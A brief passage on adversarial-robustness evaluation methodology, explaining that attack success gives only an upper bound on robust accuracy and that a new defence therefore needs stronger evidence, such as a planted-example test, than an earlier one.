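It is hard to show that a new defence is more robust than an earlier one, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An upper bound is enough for the earlier method. If an attack cuts the accuracy of iGOS to 20%, its true robust accuracy is at most 20%, apart from sampling error. The new method needs a lower bound, which an attack cannot establish. Without a mathematical proof, the evaluator can only give evidence that the attack found an adversarial example for nearly every input that has one. An evaluator with limited time should therefore start with the attack on the new defence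 when running the planted-example test and the other diagnostics.
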